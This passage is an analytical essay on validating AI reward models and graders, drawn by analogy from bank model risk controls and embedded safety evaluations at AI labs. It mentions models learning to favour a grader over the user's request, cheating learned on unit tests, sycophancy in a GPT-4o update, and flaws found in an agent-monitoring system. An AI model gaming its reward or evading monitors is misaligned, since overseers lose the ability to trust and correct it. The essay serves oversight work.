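Apollo's task comes closest to validating a grader. One of the claims it will assess is that training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers, which requires knowing what the training rewarded. In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo cites earlier work with OpenAI which found that models can increasingly favour what a grader rewards over what the user asked for as reinforcement learning continues.

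Still, none of the four tasks is to test whether a particular reward model or AI judge is accurate. OpenAI says it may share internal resources, including checkpoints, source code, training and evaluation data, monitoring systems and technical documents. The source code and data could include graders, but OpenAI doesn't list them by name.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest account of the terms. Transluce takes no payment for the six-week pilot, though OpenAI covers computing costs and provides equipment and desks. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends. Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot, OpenAI decides whether to grant it, and Transluce will publish its requests and OpenAI's refusals. Transluce controls the text of its report, but OpenAI can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce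 can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee will get the complete report, and Transluce can take disputes to the committee.

That last arrangement is more like a bank's internal audit, which also reports to the board, than a government examination. It could be quite useful for graders, because a committee that reads the unredacted findings could ask why a faulty reward is still in use. The ban on results about internal models is a bigger problem, because a grader's faults do their damage during training, when the model is still internal.

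Apollo's team of six will spend four months at OpenAI and publish two reports. According to Apollo's statement, which Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but may not ask for removals simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can report that it declined. Goodfire's findings go mainly to OpenAI's own researchers, although Goodfire will publish some lessons. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's arrangement looks a lot like contract work, and in a bank it would probably count as help for the second line of defence.

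OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). That is sensible for a security hole, which attackers could use as soon as they read about it. The case for delay is weaker for a fault in a grader. The company can repair the grader during the delay, but people may already be using the model trained with it.

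Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors' scopes were very narrow, that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Apollo has to involve OpenAI before it can have a substantive conversation with any employee the company hasn't approved in advance. Tomek Korbak, one of the three people OpenAI fired, had been the technical contact for two outside evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face attack. Korbak called Altman's September pledge an overpromise that the company now wanted to drop quietly.

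OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It also said that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it has a process for confirming what they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. By early December the disagreement also covered the pilot itself. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that, according to Apollo, OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, which could keep Apollo from reaching a firm conclusion.

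Access to a company's Slack matters because the first sign of a bad grader is often a casual remark, such as testers expressing unease about GPT-4o. Such remarks rarely appear in the documents a company prepares for outside reviewers.

### What METR saw and what it could publish

METR has already completed one assessment from inside Anthropic, on how much AI is speeding up the company's research. It did not cover graders, but it shows how redaction works in practice. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked there from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing and staff numbers. METR took no payment, but it accepted free use of Anthropic's models, mostly to analyse data.

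In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised METR. METR disclosed at the top of the report that Anthropic "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information for this assessment. METR could still share its main conclusions about risk, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and explain how far its findings depended on the redacted evidence. It published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss.

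Anthropic said it made the redactions because the information could speed up other AI developers. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check but defended them as protecting commercially sensitive details. McCandlish also said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. METR did not endorse Anthropic's reason and wrote that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

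The redactions keep readers from fully checking METR's estimate. One part of the evidence that METR could discuss was a benchmark index, which since October 2025 had risen about 1.9 times as fast as before. Under other reasonable assumptions, the figure ranged from 1.1, which would mean almost no acceleration, to 2.9, nearly a tripling, so the index alone can't settle how large the acceleration was. METR preferred a figure of about two partly because of evidence that outsiders can't see, and even METR and Anthropic's researchers were quite unsure how to interpret much of that evidence.

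Findings about graders would probably be redacted more heavily. Anthropic gives training information as an example of what is commercially sensitive, and competitors would like to copy a good rubric or reward model. METR might be able to report that a grader was unreliable on medical questions, but not publish the rubric or the answers the grader wrongly scored highly.

Access to the private version of Anthropic's August risk report was still useful. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled its pace. Brinsa reports that the private version was less definite, with a central estimate just below a twofold speed-up and a higher figure considered plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed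 that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, which readers of only the public version would have had little reason to suspect.

### The missing power to compel

Hill objects to the comparison with banking because an embedded evaluator can investigate and report but can't make the company do anything. Evaluators have no legal power to stop a model's training or release, and Hill doubts they can achieve much without it. If the company picks its evaluators, controls what they see and can ignore their conclusions, Hill thinks the result looks like an internal compliance department, which Anthropic could set up now without government help. Hill also finds it unusual that the companies seem to want a regulator to inspect them and tell the public that all is well.

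This criticism is about standing, and the comparison with bank supervisors does fail there. If METR found that a reward model was teaching Claude to deceive people, it could tell Anthropic and, subject to redactions, the public, but training would continue if Anthropic disagreed. A supervisor could order a bank in the same position to act.

Albert Ziegler, who leads AI work at the security company XBOW and tests unreleased models for several developers, confirms in the same report that evaluators have no veto. He says they can still find and record risks that the developer missed, which forces the developer to make an informed decision before release. That may be enough for a well-meaning company in a hurry. OpenAI would have found it harder to release the GPT-4o update if an outsider had recorded beforehand that no release test covered sycophancy.

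Publicity gives evaluators some influence too. In its review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) found that the evidence did not adequately support the company's conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low. Anthropic had relied on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions, and had counted one missing response as a "no". METR still agreed with the conclusion because of later evidence from outside the report, but it expected Anthropic to revise the public version in line with its comments. Bank validators make a similar distinction when a model's answer is reasonable but the developers' argument for it doesn't hold up.

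Bank examiners, by contrast, can order changes, but most of their findings are confidential, so the public seldom learns what they objected to. 凤凰网 reports that Hill also acknowledges that bank supervision has failed to prevent major collapses, that critics have accused supervisors of being too close to the banks, and that the cost of supervision may favour large firms over small ones. Even so, if a supervisor is too close to a bank, a successor can still use the supervisor's powers, whereas an evaluator has no powers once the company stops inviting them.

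### METR's ties and size

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not, because METR isn't independent, doesn't have enough staff and has no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke. The evidence against its independence is METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. METR also works out of a research centre that hosts some of those employees. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have to withdraw, and Gyges thinks the same standard would probably disqualify METR.

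METR depends on AI companies for access rather than money. It raised about $71 million in funding commitments between February and August 2026, according to its list of updates. METR has been fairly open about this dependence. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, it said that it needs good working relationships with companies and that this affected its choices. It let any company withdraw from the exercise without the public finding out, set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions, and sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. METR says it still stands by its conclusions.

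METR's published reviews are the best evidence of its independence. An evaluator that Anthropic had captured would be unlikely to report a miscounted survey response or suggest that the company's models had crossed a warning threshold. But we can't tell from these reviews what METR chose not to contest, and friendship is more likely to affect those choices than to produce a false statement. Rotating staff and requiring them to declare relationships would help. OpenAI's protocols have a section on conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods.

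The doubts about staffing are harder to answer. Two and a half people worked for eleven weeks, or about half a person-year. They spent it on a single question about a company that has been creating training tasks, each with its own grader, faster than it could vet them. A small team can find faults. In three weeks, one employee of METR and one of Redwood Research found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents. But it is much harder to show that few faults remain.

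Random sampling would let a small team of outside evaluators check a company's graders without testing all of them. If 5% of the graders are faulty, a random sample of 60 has about a 95% chance of including at least one faulty grader (1 − 0.95⁶⁰). The evaluators must draw the sample themselves from a complete list. If the company chooses the 60, finding no faults is only weak evidence that the rest are sound. The company's own validators could then test every important grader while the outsiders retest a sample, much as a bank's internal auditors check the work of its second line.

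### What a validator of graders needs to see

Much of this material is too sensitive to publish, for a reason that has nothing to do with competitors. If a rubric circulates on the internet, it may end up in the training data of the next model, which could then learn the test. But a validator can work with the material on the company's premises and publish error rates without the rubric itself. Before approving a grader, the validator needs:

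- The exact text of the rubrics and the judge's instructions, the code of any program checks, and the rule that combines their scores. Scale AI's medical rubrics rewarded answers for including things but hardly penalised errors, and a reader could have noticed that before training began. The rule for combining scores matters just as much, as the GPT-4o update showed.

- The reward model's parameters, or at least the ability to have it score any answer the validator chooses. Scoring access is enough for tests that alter an answer and watch the reward. Looking for a bias inside the model, as Fein and colleagues did with length, requires the parameters.

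- Samples of the human labels, with both answers in each pair, the instructions the labellers worked from and every labeller's individual verdict. A majority verdict hides how often people disagreed. The validator should draw the sample and be able to order new labels from people who don't report to the developers.

- Training logs, including the reward, the KL divergence, the held-out scores and any alarms, along with saved checkpoints of the policy. The validator can use the checkpoints to generate current answers and test the grader on those.

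- A complete change history that records each new version of a grader, each edit to a rubric, each replacement of a vendor's model and each new weight, with the date and the name of the person who approved it. It should also record which parts of the model's output each reward or penalty applies to. Google's accidental penalty on its model's written reasoning was a mistake of that kind, and a validator who had only the grader and its test scores would have had no way to find it.

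## What the banks' record shows

Bank validators already have most of the access that a validator of graders would need, so the banks' record is the best available guide to what such access achieves. Outside inspectors have found thousands of faults in models that banks were already using, and banks' estimates have tended to err in the direction that saves the bank money. Most of this evidence concerns models that measure trading risk or set capital requirements, where banks gain most from a low estimate, so it may make the scorecards that banks use to approve loans look worse than they are.

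### The London Whale

In 2012 JPMorgan Chase's Chief Investment Office lost at least $6.2 billion on credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether companies default. The trader behind the positions became known as the London Whale because of their size. The bank's own task force and the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, in *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013), both found serious faults in a risk model that the bank's internal reviewers had approved in early 2012.

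The model calculated value at risk (VaR), a loss that a portfolio should exceed on only a small share of days, in this case 5%. With a VaR of $100 million, the office should have lost more than that on about one trading day in 20. Banks set limits on VaR, so traders can take larger positions when the figure is lower.

The man who built the new model had never developed a VaR model before and didn't get enough support, according to the task force report, which the consultant Henrico Dolfing (2024) quotes. The model ran on a series of spreadsheets, and someone had to copy and paste data from one to the next. Business Insider's *How The London Whale Debacle Is Partly The Result Of An Error* quotes an email of 23 January 2012 in which the developer's manager, a trader, told him to "keep the pressure on our friends in Model Validation". The task force found some evidence that the reviewers hurried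 as a result.

The reviewers noticed the spreadsheets and warned that the manual process was "error prone", according to ISG's *The Spreadsheet and the Whale* (2013), but they approved the model anyway. Dolfing adds that they did only limited back-testing, which means comparing the model's estimates with actual losses, and didn't compare its results with the old model's. That comparison would have shown a large gap, because the new model halved the office's calculated risk overnight, according to the Senate report as quoted in Insider Monkey's *JPMorgan Chase & Co. (JPM)*. The bank should have explained the gap before switching, even though it didn't prove that the new model was wrong.

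A spreadsheet error probably accounts for part of the drop. The spreadsheet divided the change in a rate by the sum of its old and new values, when the modeller had intended to divide by their average. Because the sum is twice the average, the error halved every movement the formula measured and made the market look calmer than it was. A rise from 100 to 110, for example, would be recorded as 4.8% instead of 9.5%. Treasury & Risk's *Spreadsheet Snags* (2013) confirms that the error lowered the VaR.

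The bank withdrew the model in May 2012. Under the American guidance on model risk, by then a year old, the reviewers should have done almost everything they had skipped. They knew enough to spot the weakness but apparently lacked the standing to hold the model back until someone fixed it. According to the magazine CFO, the task force also found that some of the office's risk managers did not feel independent enough to challenge its practices, and that its new chief risk officer was still learning the job while the traders built their positions. In its *CIO Task Force Update* (2012), the bank conceded that scrutiny of the office had not kept up with the growing complexity of its work.

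Another of JPMorgan's models correctly indicated that losses could reach $6.3 billion, but a risk manager in the office dismissed the figure. OpenAI made a similar choice with the GPT-4o update. Both organisations had conflicting evidence and believed the part that let them go ahead.

The traders' bets caused the loss, not the faulty model by itself. The Los Angeles Times (2013) reported that the senators also accused the office of ignoring risk limits and hiding losses. The senators' report criticised the OCC, the bank's regulator, for failing to discover and properly investigate the trades. The task force's account needs some caution, because the bank was investigating itself. Fortune (2013) noted that much of the blame fell on junior staff and on executives who had already left. But the senators had no such reason to protect the bank's managers, and they were at least as harsh about the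 model.

An AI company could easily repeat this mistake. Suppose a team replaces its safety judge shortly before a release, and the new judge reports half as many failures. The new judge may be better, or it may miss half of the failures the old one caught. The team can find out by having people review the answers on which the two judges disagree, but it has little reason to want to delay the release for that review.

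### What the ECB's inspectors found

The London Whale is a single case, famous because it went so badly. The ECB's *Targeted Review of Internal Models* (2021) is much broader, covering essentially all the large euro-area banks that use their own models to calculate capital requirements. The ECB launched the project in 2016, and its inspectors carried out 200 on-site investigations at 65 banks, using common methods and data requests. They recorded more than 5,800 findings and rated about 30% of them as severe.

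| What inspectors examined | Investigations with at least one severe finding |
|---|---|
| Probability of default, loans to households and small firms | 67% |
| Loss given default, same loans | 95% |
| Both estimates, loans to large companies and banks | 96% |
| VaR method for trading risk | About 60% |

Loss given default is the share of a loan that the bank loses when the borrower defaults. It can take years to measure because the bank has to wait for repayments and collateral sales and decide how to discount them. Defaults are easier to count, which probably helps explain why default estimates had fewer severe faults. Grading a chatbot's answer is more like measuring loss given default than counting defaults.

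Some of the faults were elementary. The rules require a bank to average its yearly default rates, but in several investigations inspectors found that banks had instead divided their total defaults over all years by their total borrowers. This gives more weight to years with more borrowers. In the ECB's example, a growing bank had 25 defaults among 500 borrowers in its first year (5.0%) and 55 among 2,400 in its seventh (2.3%). Averaging the seven yearly rates gives 3.1%, while the banks' method gives 2.7% because the bank had more borrowers in the later years, when default rates were lower.

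Inspectors also found weaknesses in validation itself. Banks often lacked suitable tests or thresholds for back-testing, ranking power and stability, and some had not made their validators properly independent. When the ECB reviewed 55 banks' general arrangements for using models, internal validation accounted for 14 of its 45 formal findings, more than any other topic.

The review had a large effect on capital. Regulators weight each loan by its risk and require capital as a percentage of the weighted total. The ECB estimated that the restrictions it imposed and the model changes it approved would raise the weighted total for the models it had inspected by 12%, or about €275 billion. At the basic requirement of 8%, that is €22 billion more capital. Of the 253 decisions that followed the investigations, 74% contained at least one restriction on how a bank could use a model, such as a minimum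 value for its loss estimates. Each restriction stays in place until the ECB confirms that the bank has fixed the fault, so the bank can't profit from a low estimate during repairs that often take more than a year.

These figures overstate the number of plain errors. The ECB acknowledges that some findings arose because the rules were unclear or national supervisors interpreted them differently. The 12% also includes deliberately cautious minimum values. The ECB concluded that banks could generally keep using their models. More than 70% of investigations into loans to households and small firms found no severe problems with how banks calculated yearly default rates.

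Even so, this is good evidence that outsiders can find serious faults that a bank's validators have missed or left uncorrected. But supervisors had already approved many of these models, so outside inspection had failed once. The review's success was probably due to its depth and to its use of the same method at 65 banks, which let the teams see when one bank's choices were unusual.

### When a low estimate saves money

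If banks made only honest mistakes, their risk estimates should be sometimes too high and sometimes too low. Researchers have tested this by comparing banks that estimate the same risk but gain different amounts from a low estimate.

The clearest test comes from Germany. *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) uses the central bank's register of loans of at least €1.5 million. From 2007, German banks could use their own estimates of default probability to calculate capital requirements, and 45 of the 1,603 banks in the data chose to. They moved their loans to the new system one portfolio at a time, as supervisors approved the models. So for several years, a company could have loans from two of these banks, one whose estimate of the company's default probability affected that bank's capital requirement and one whose estimate did not yet.

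Both banks were estimating the chance that this company would default within a year. Yet between 2008 and 2012, estimates for the same company in the same year were 22% to 29% lower when they affected the bank's capital. If a bank whose capital was unaffected estimated the chance at 1%, a bank whose capital was affected would typically estimate it at 0.71% to 0.78%.

For loans where the banks' estimates affected capital requirements, actual defaults exceeded the estimates in every year. For other loans, the estimates were about right in the first year and slightly too high afterwards. The gap was widest among the loans that banks rated safest, where the capital formula is steepest, so a small reduction in the estimate lowers required capital the most. In the lowest quarter of estimates, banks predicted that 0.06% of borrowers would default, and 0.53% did. Behn and colleagues calculate that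 with accurate estimates, the banks would have needed €34.7 billion more capital for the unsecured part of these loans, an increase of 76%.

The banks seem to have known more than they reported. They charged higher interest on loans their capital models rated as safer, even when lending to the same company in the same year. Banks with less spare capital also reported lower risk estimates for the same company than better-capitalised banks did.

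A validator could easily have missed this, because the approved models ranked borrowers better than the other models did, even though they were poorly calibrated. The bias was concentrated in new lending, so it did not arise simply from banks lowering their risk estimates for existing loans when a portfolio moved to the new system. For loans made in the year after the reform, the models underestimated defaults by 0.8 percentage points more in 2009, and about one percentage point more in 2010, than for loans made in the year before it.

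Behn and colleagues offer two explanations. Loan officers may have left out unfavourable information that was hard to verify, such as doubts about a company's management. Or each bank may have won business from the companies that its model overrated, since it could offer them better terms. The second explanation doesn't require dishonesty and closely resembles best-of-n sampling, which picks the answers that a grader overrates. Behn and colleagues can't rule out this second explanation, but they think the higher interest rates show that the banks knew about the risk.

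The researchers also suggest that supervisors missed the bias because they had hundreds of models to check and examined them one at a time. The loans covered by any one model include too few defaults to reveal a modest bias. The researchers found it by analyzing all the banks' loans together.

Plosser and Santos (2018), in *Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models*, made a similar comparison among syndicated loans, in which several banks lend jointly to one borrower. Banks with less capital reported lower risk for the same loan, and the effect was stronger for large, risky and opaque loans. In an earlier version, *Banks' incentives and the quality of internal risk models*, the difference in default probability across a whole portfolio was as large as one percentage point. Weakly capitalised banks' estimates also explained the loans' interest rates less well, which suggests they contained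 less information.

But most disagreement between banks may be innocent. Firestone and Rezende (2013), in *Are Banks' Internal Risk Parameters Consistent?*, studied loans rated by at least two of nine large American banks. Estimates of default probability varied a good deal, but only a few banks' estimates were consistently higher or lower than the others'. The two studies are compatible if estimates differ mainly because of judgement and chance, and banks short of capital also tend to make lower ones.

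In *The Strategic Underreporting of Bank Risk*, Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017) tested banks' reported trading risk by counting violations, the days on which a bank lost more than its reported VaR. When a bank's equity fell, it had substantially more violations in the following quarter. In a 2014 draft of the study, a fall in equity of one standard deviation was followed by three times as many violations. Underreporting was most frequent when the whole financial system was under strain, which is when regulators most needed accurate reports.

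Banks lose equity in turbulent markets, when a VaR model based on calmer times will fail even if nobody has biased it. To separate this effect from underreporting, Begley and colleagues used a feature of the international capital rules, which multiply a bank's VaR by a number that depends on its violations over the past 250 trading days. The multiplier is 3 for up to four violations, jumps at the fifth and reaches 4 at ten. The gain from underreporting therefore changes abruptly at certain counts, although market conditions do not. The researchers tested for the incentive at one such break, and the result supported their explanation.

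The multiplier is a control that takes effect automatically, without an examiner having to win an argument. JPMorgan's multiplier rose in 2025 after a run of violations that bankers blamed on markets unsettled by tariffs, according to Global Trading's *JP Morgan slapped with capital penalty after banks lose $631m*. The bankers may have been right, because even a perfect model will sometimes incur the penalty by chance. These rules use a VaR that losses should exceed on 1% of days, so a perfect model has about an 11% chance of five or more violations in 250 days.

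### What a lenient grader is worth

An AI company's incentives depend on how it uses the grader. If the grader is too lenient in training, the company gets a worse product, so it has good reason to fix it. But a lenient grader in a release test lets the company launch sooner and publish better safety results. The German banks' incentives were similarly split. The interest rates they charged reflected the risk, but the estimates they reported for capital did not. Outsiders should therefore look hardest at graders whose scores decide a release or appear in a public safety report.

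Such a grader can be lenient without anyone falsifying anything. Suppose a company will release a model only if it gives dangerous answers to fewer than 1% of test prompts, and the measured rate is 0.8%, 1.1% or 1.4%, depending on which of three reasonable AI judges is used. A team under pressure can find honest arguments for the first judge, and a validator who looks only at that judge will find nothing improper. Banks underreported risk most when they were short of capital. If the studies of banks are a guide, a team is most likely to choose the lenient judge when the company is behind its competitors or the model is close to the limit.

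The researchers' methods would also work on graders. An outside evaluator could have several companies' release judges score the same answers, and check whether the most lenient judge belongs to the company whose model is closest to its limit. Within one company, the evaluator could compare judges that decide releases with judges that staff use only for research. After release, the company could measure the rate of harmful answers in a random sample of conversations and compare it with its forecast.

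How a company uses its own systems may be as informative as the interest rates were in Germany. If it reports that a model is very unlikely to misuse its access, but won't let the model work unsupervised on the company's own servers, its staff probably don't believe the report. A handful of companies with a few major releases a year can't produce nearly as much data as the 237,985 loan records behind some of the German results, but having two judges grade the same few hundred answers would be enough to detect a large gap between them.

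### What can be said for the controls

None of these studies compares banks that had model risk controls with similar banks that didn't. American regulators issued their guidance in 2011 to all the banks they supervised, and stricter capital rules and stress tests arrived in the same decade. If models improved, it would be hard to tell which reform caused the improvement. Failures are also better documented than successes. When a validator stops a bad model, there is no loss for the Senate to investigate, so nobody knows how many losses like JPMorgan's the controls have prevented.

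Some evidence favours the controls. German models that supervisors had approved ranked borrowers better than those still awaiting approval, although this may be because banks submitted their best models first. More recent estimates also look better calibrated in European Banking Authority staff's tests of loans from 2017 to 2024. The ECB was inspecting models for part of that period, which may have helped.

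American guidance also spread to other countries. The consultancy CRA, which sells services to banks in this field, describes it in *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) as the template for supervisors around the world. This shows that other regulators thought the guidance sensible, but it is weaker evidence that the guidance works than a fall in errors would be.

Regulatory changes in 2026 could eventually allow a better comparison. American regulators have relaxed their expectations while Canadian regulators are about to broaden theirs, and the new American guidance is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Researchers could compare banks' models between the two countries, or above and below that threshold, but they would probably need several years of data that include a recession.

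Based on their results, Behn and colleagues favour simpler rules that leave banks less discretion. They doubt that having supervisors supply the models would solve the problem, since banks would adapt to those too. The Basel Committee has gone some way towards limiting discretion. Its final standards, according to the ECB's report, no longer let banks use their own loss estimates for certain loans that seldom default, where there are few outcomes to check an estimate against. By the same reasoning, an AI company should have the least freedom to choose its own grader where real failures are rarest, as in tests for catastrophic misuse.

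### The argument over loosening the American guidance

When American regulators replaced their model risk guidance in April 2026, they wanted banks to concentrate on their most important models, and they left out generative AI because it was changing too fast. Banks broadly liked the new guidance. The American Bankers Association said it made room for responsible innovation, according to *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* (2026), an opinion article in American Banker. The article agrees that regulators had written the old guidance for conventional statistical models, and that applying it rigidly to language models created uncertainty and slowed even careful projects.

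There was also a procedural complaint. The article notes that the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, had concluded that the 2011 guidance was legally a rule. Agencies have to submit rules to Congress, so banks could reasonably object that examiners were enforcing a rule issued as guidance.

The article mainly objects that the regulators removed a framework without replacing it. Examiners can still ask how a bank tests its AI systems, but the bank no longer knows what answer they expect. Its greatest concern is AI agents that pass work to one another, because one agent's mistake becomes the next one's input, and the old practice of naming an owner and a validator for each model doesn't cover a chain of agents. The OCC's November framework answers part of the article's complaint by giving examiners a common list of topics, though it creates no new duties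 for banks.

CRA found that many people who manage model risk were relieved to be able to spend their time on the models that matter most, but worried about the gap on generative AI. CRA adds that the narrower definition of a model may exclude some common machine-learning methods, such as those that sort customers into groups. It also warns banks not to read "financial consequences" too narrowly, since a model that breaks fair-lending law can lead to penalties. The banks that CRA describes also blame poor data, tight budgets and a shortage of skilled staff for slow progress with AI, which may weaken the case for faster adoption.

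The record supports one part of the loosening, the focus on the most important models. The ECB took this approach with credit models and still found many problems. But under the new American approach, each bank largely decides for itself which models are important and how hard to test them, and the studies of incentives suggest that banks will tend to make these decisions in ways that save them money.

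The higher bar for examiners' formal findings is harder to defend, because material harm is often difficult to foresee from a single bank's records. In Germany, the underestimates became clear only when researchers pooled five years of loans from 45 banks. At JPMorgan in January 2012, an examiner could have pointed to a hurried review and a chain of spreadsheets, but would have struggled to show that they would lead to a large loss. ISG notes that the office had been profitable and apparently well controlled until the losses emerged.

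## Could an AI company run these controls?

JPMorgan's reviewers noticed the spreadsheets behind the trading model and approved it anyway, apparently in a hurry. An AI company's validators would also be rushed. Whether they could do the job depends on how many graders the company uses, how often the graders change, and how many hours people need to test them. A rough budget suggests that money is a smaller obstacle than the delay before training starts and the rare faults that no affordable number of human labels would reveal.

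### Listing and ranking the graders

Banks begin with an inventory, a list of every model in use. Deloitte's *EMEA Model Risk Management Survey 2025* (2025) covers 87 banks in Europe, the Middle East and South Africa. Excluding outliers, small banks listed 58 models on average, medium-sized banks 132 and large banks 365. The largest inventory had 3,774 models. Large banks record 63 pieces of information about each model on average. The software can be basic, since 24% of the banks manage model risk in Excel.

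An AI company first has to decide what counts as one grader. If each criterion counted separately, the small *Autorubric* training run would have needed about 2,800 inventory entries, because it used 402 prompts with about seven criteria each. A single entry for the AI judge would be too coarse. *Who judges the judges?* (2026) tested small language models as judges of regulatory compliance and found that a judge's validity depended on the criterion and the wording of the prompt as well as on the model. One model scored 75.0% on transparency with the questions in their original order, but 66.7% when the researchers averaged its scores over three different orders.

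Consultants to banks take a similar view of generative AI. McKinsey's *Evolving model risk management in the age of AI* recommends ranking each use of a language model separately, because the same model can do both trivial and dangerous jobs. The consultancy iason (2026) summarises a paper that proposes listing the whole workflow as one item and recording its parts. For graders, a sensible entry would cover one reward model or judge, using one rubric or template on one family of prompts. It would record the policy the grader may train, the grader's share of the total reward, the date and result of its last test, and the earlier version to use if it fails.

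The table shows what such an inventory might look like for a hypothetical training run with 300 graders, ranked by exposure and purpose as in the 2026 American guidance. A leading company's run could easily have more than 300.

| Graders | Number | Exposure | Purpose | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main reward models for chat | 2 | Most training prompts | Shape everyday behaviour | Top |
| Release judges | 3 | A few thousand test prompts | Help decide whether to release the model | Top |
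| Judges of tasks that use real tools | 5 | A small share of prompts | Train actions that could do harm outside the company | Top |
| Rubric judges for medicine, law and other subjects | 40 | About 1% of prompts each | Train one skill each | Middle |
| Unit tests and answer checkers | 250 | Far below 1% each | Train one narrow skill each | Bottom |

The weakness of this ranking is that the training graders all shape the same policy, so cheating learned on a unit test in the bottom row can spread, as it did in Anthropic's experiment. The company should therefore use the ranking to set how many human labels each grader gets, but check every grader for loopholes. It can automate much of that check by submitting programs that do nothing, or that exit early with a success signal, and rejecting any test that passes them.

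In a survey by ProSight (2026), an association for bank risk managers, about 30% of institutions said they did not validate their lowest-risk models. Banks also complain that they spend scarce resources on models of limited importance, according to *Lower-risk models face excessive reviews, banks say*. That complaint is reasonable for a bank, but an AI company can't safely ignore even its minor graders.

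### Reward Reports and system cards

Gilbert and colleagues proposed an early template for this kind of record in *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (2022). A Reward Report sets out what a system is supposed to optimise, the assumptions behind that choice, and how the designers will evaluate the results. The designers add to it as the system changes. One worked example covers Meta's chatbot BlenderBot 3. The emphasis on updates suits graders well, but the report describes a whole system, so a company with 300 graders would need a shorter version for each important one.

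Developers publish much less than this in their technical reports and system cards. Even StepFun's report, which is much more detailed than Google's on Gemini 2.5, is far from an inventory. Outsiders have learned more from accounts of failures, such as OpenAI's explanation of the GPT-4o update and Google's description, in its Gemini 4 Argon safety report, of the misplaced penalty. These accounts suggest that a company can disclose a lot about its rewards without revealing a rubric.

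### Which changes need a new test

An inventory goes out of date as soon as someone edits a rubric. The EU has detailed rules for the equivalent problem in banking. A bank needs its supervisor's permission before it makes a material change to an approved credit model, and it must notify the supervisor of other changes. A 2014 European Commission regulation defined "material". A change qualified if, for example, it reduced the risk-weighted total for the loans covered by the model by 15% or more, or if it altered something as basic as the definition of default. The numerical test applied only to reductions because they lower the capital a bank must hold.

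An AI company could copy that asymmetry for its release judges by treating any change that lowers the reported failure rate as material. For training graders, it could keep a fixed set of 1,000 pairs of answers and recalculate each answer's total reward after a change. If the preferred answer switched in more than, say, 20 pairs, someone would validate the change before training continued. The test has to use the total reward to catch faulty combinations like the one in the GPT-4o update.

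| Change | Response |
|---|---|
| New judge model, including a vendor's update | Have both judges score the same answers, and label those where they disagree |
| New criterion, weight or question order | Recalculate the total reward on the fixed pairs |
| New base model, or a policy that has moved beyond its approved distance | Label the policy's current answers and repeat the accuracy test |
| New source of prompts | Label a sample from that source |
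| Reward applied to a different part of the output | Have a second person check the settings before training starts |
| Corrected spelling in the documentation | Log it |

Testing a change of judge takes little labelling if people label only the answers on which the two judges disagree. *Damage Predicts Recovery* (2026), a study of compressed language models for finance, used two judges, one from DeepSeek and one from Anthropic's Claude family, to score the same 3,000 answers. They disagreed on 252. When two judges give the same pass-or-fail verdict, they are either both right or both wrong, so only the disagreements can show which is more accurate. One of the researchers labelled all 252 and agreed with the DeepSeek judge about three times out of five. Those labels showed which judge was more accurate as well as labelling all 3,000 answers would have. To estimate how often both judges were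 wrong, the researcher also had to label a sample of 252 answers on which they agreed.

A judge may need a new test when the model it grades changes, even if the judge itself does not. *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (2026) had already collected answers for validating its judge when Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 5.5. The study replaced Sonnet 5 with the new model and checked the judge against the researchers' own labels on an additional sample of the new model's answers. In training, every large update to the policy likewise changes the model being graded.

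The rules help only if the company sets them before it is under pressure. KPMG advises banks to define in advance what triggers retraining, which changes are material, and which tests a model must pass before use. It warns that a backlog of unfinished tests, which it calls "validation debt", slows delivery and increases risk.

### How banks test language models and judges

Banks have the staff and habits for this work, so their treatment of language models is a useful test of whether the controls are feasible. The trade publication Risk.net surveyed 13 banks in 2026 and found that only Bank of America and Goldman Sachs validated language models by default, according to its *Risk Management* page. The rest, including Citi and JPMorgan, decided whether to validate them based on the level of risk.

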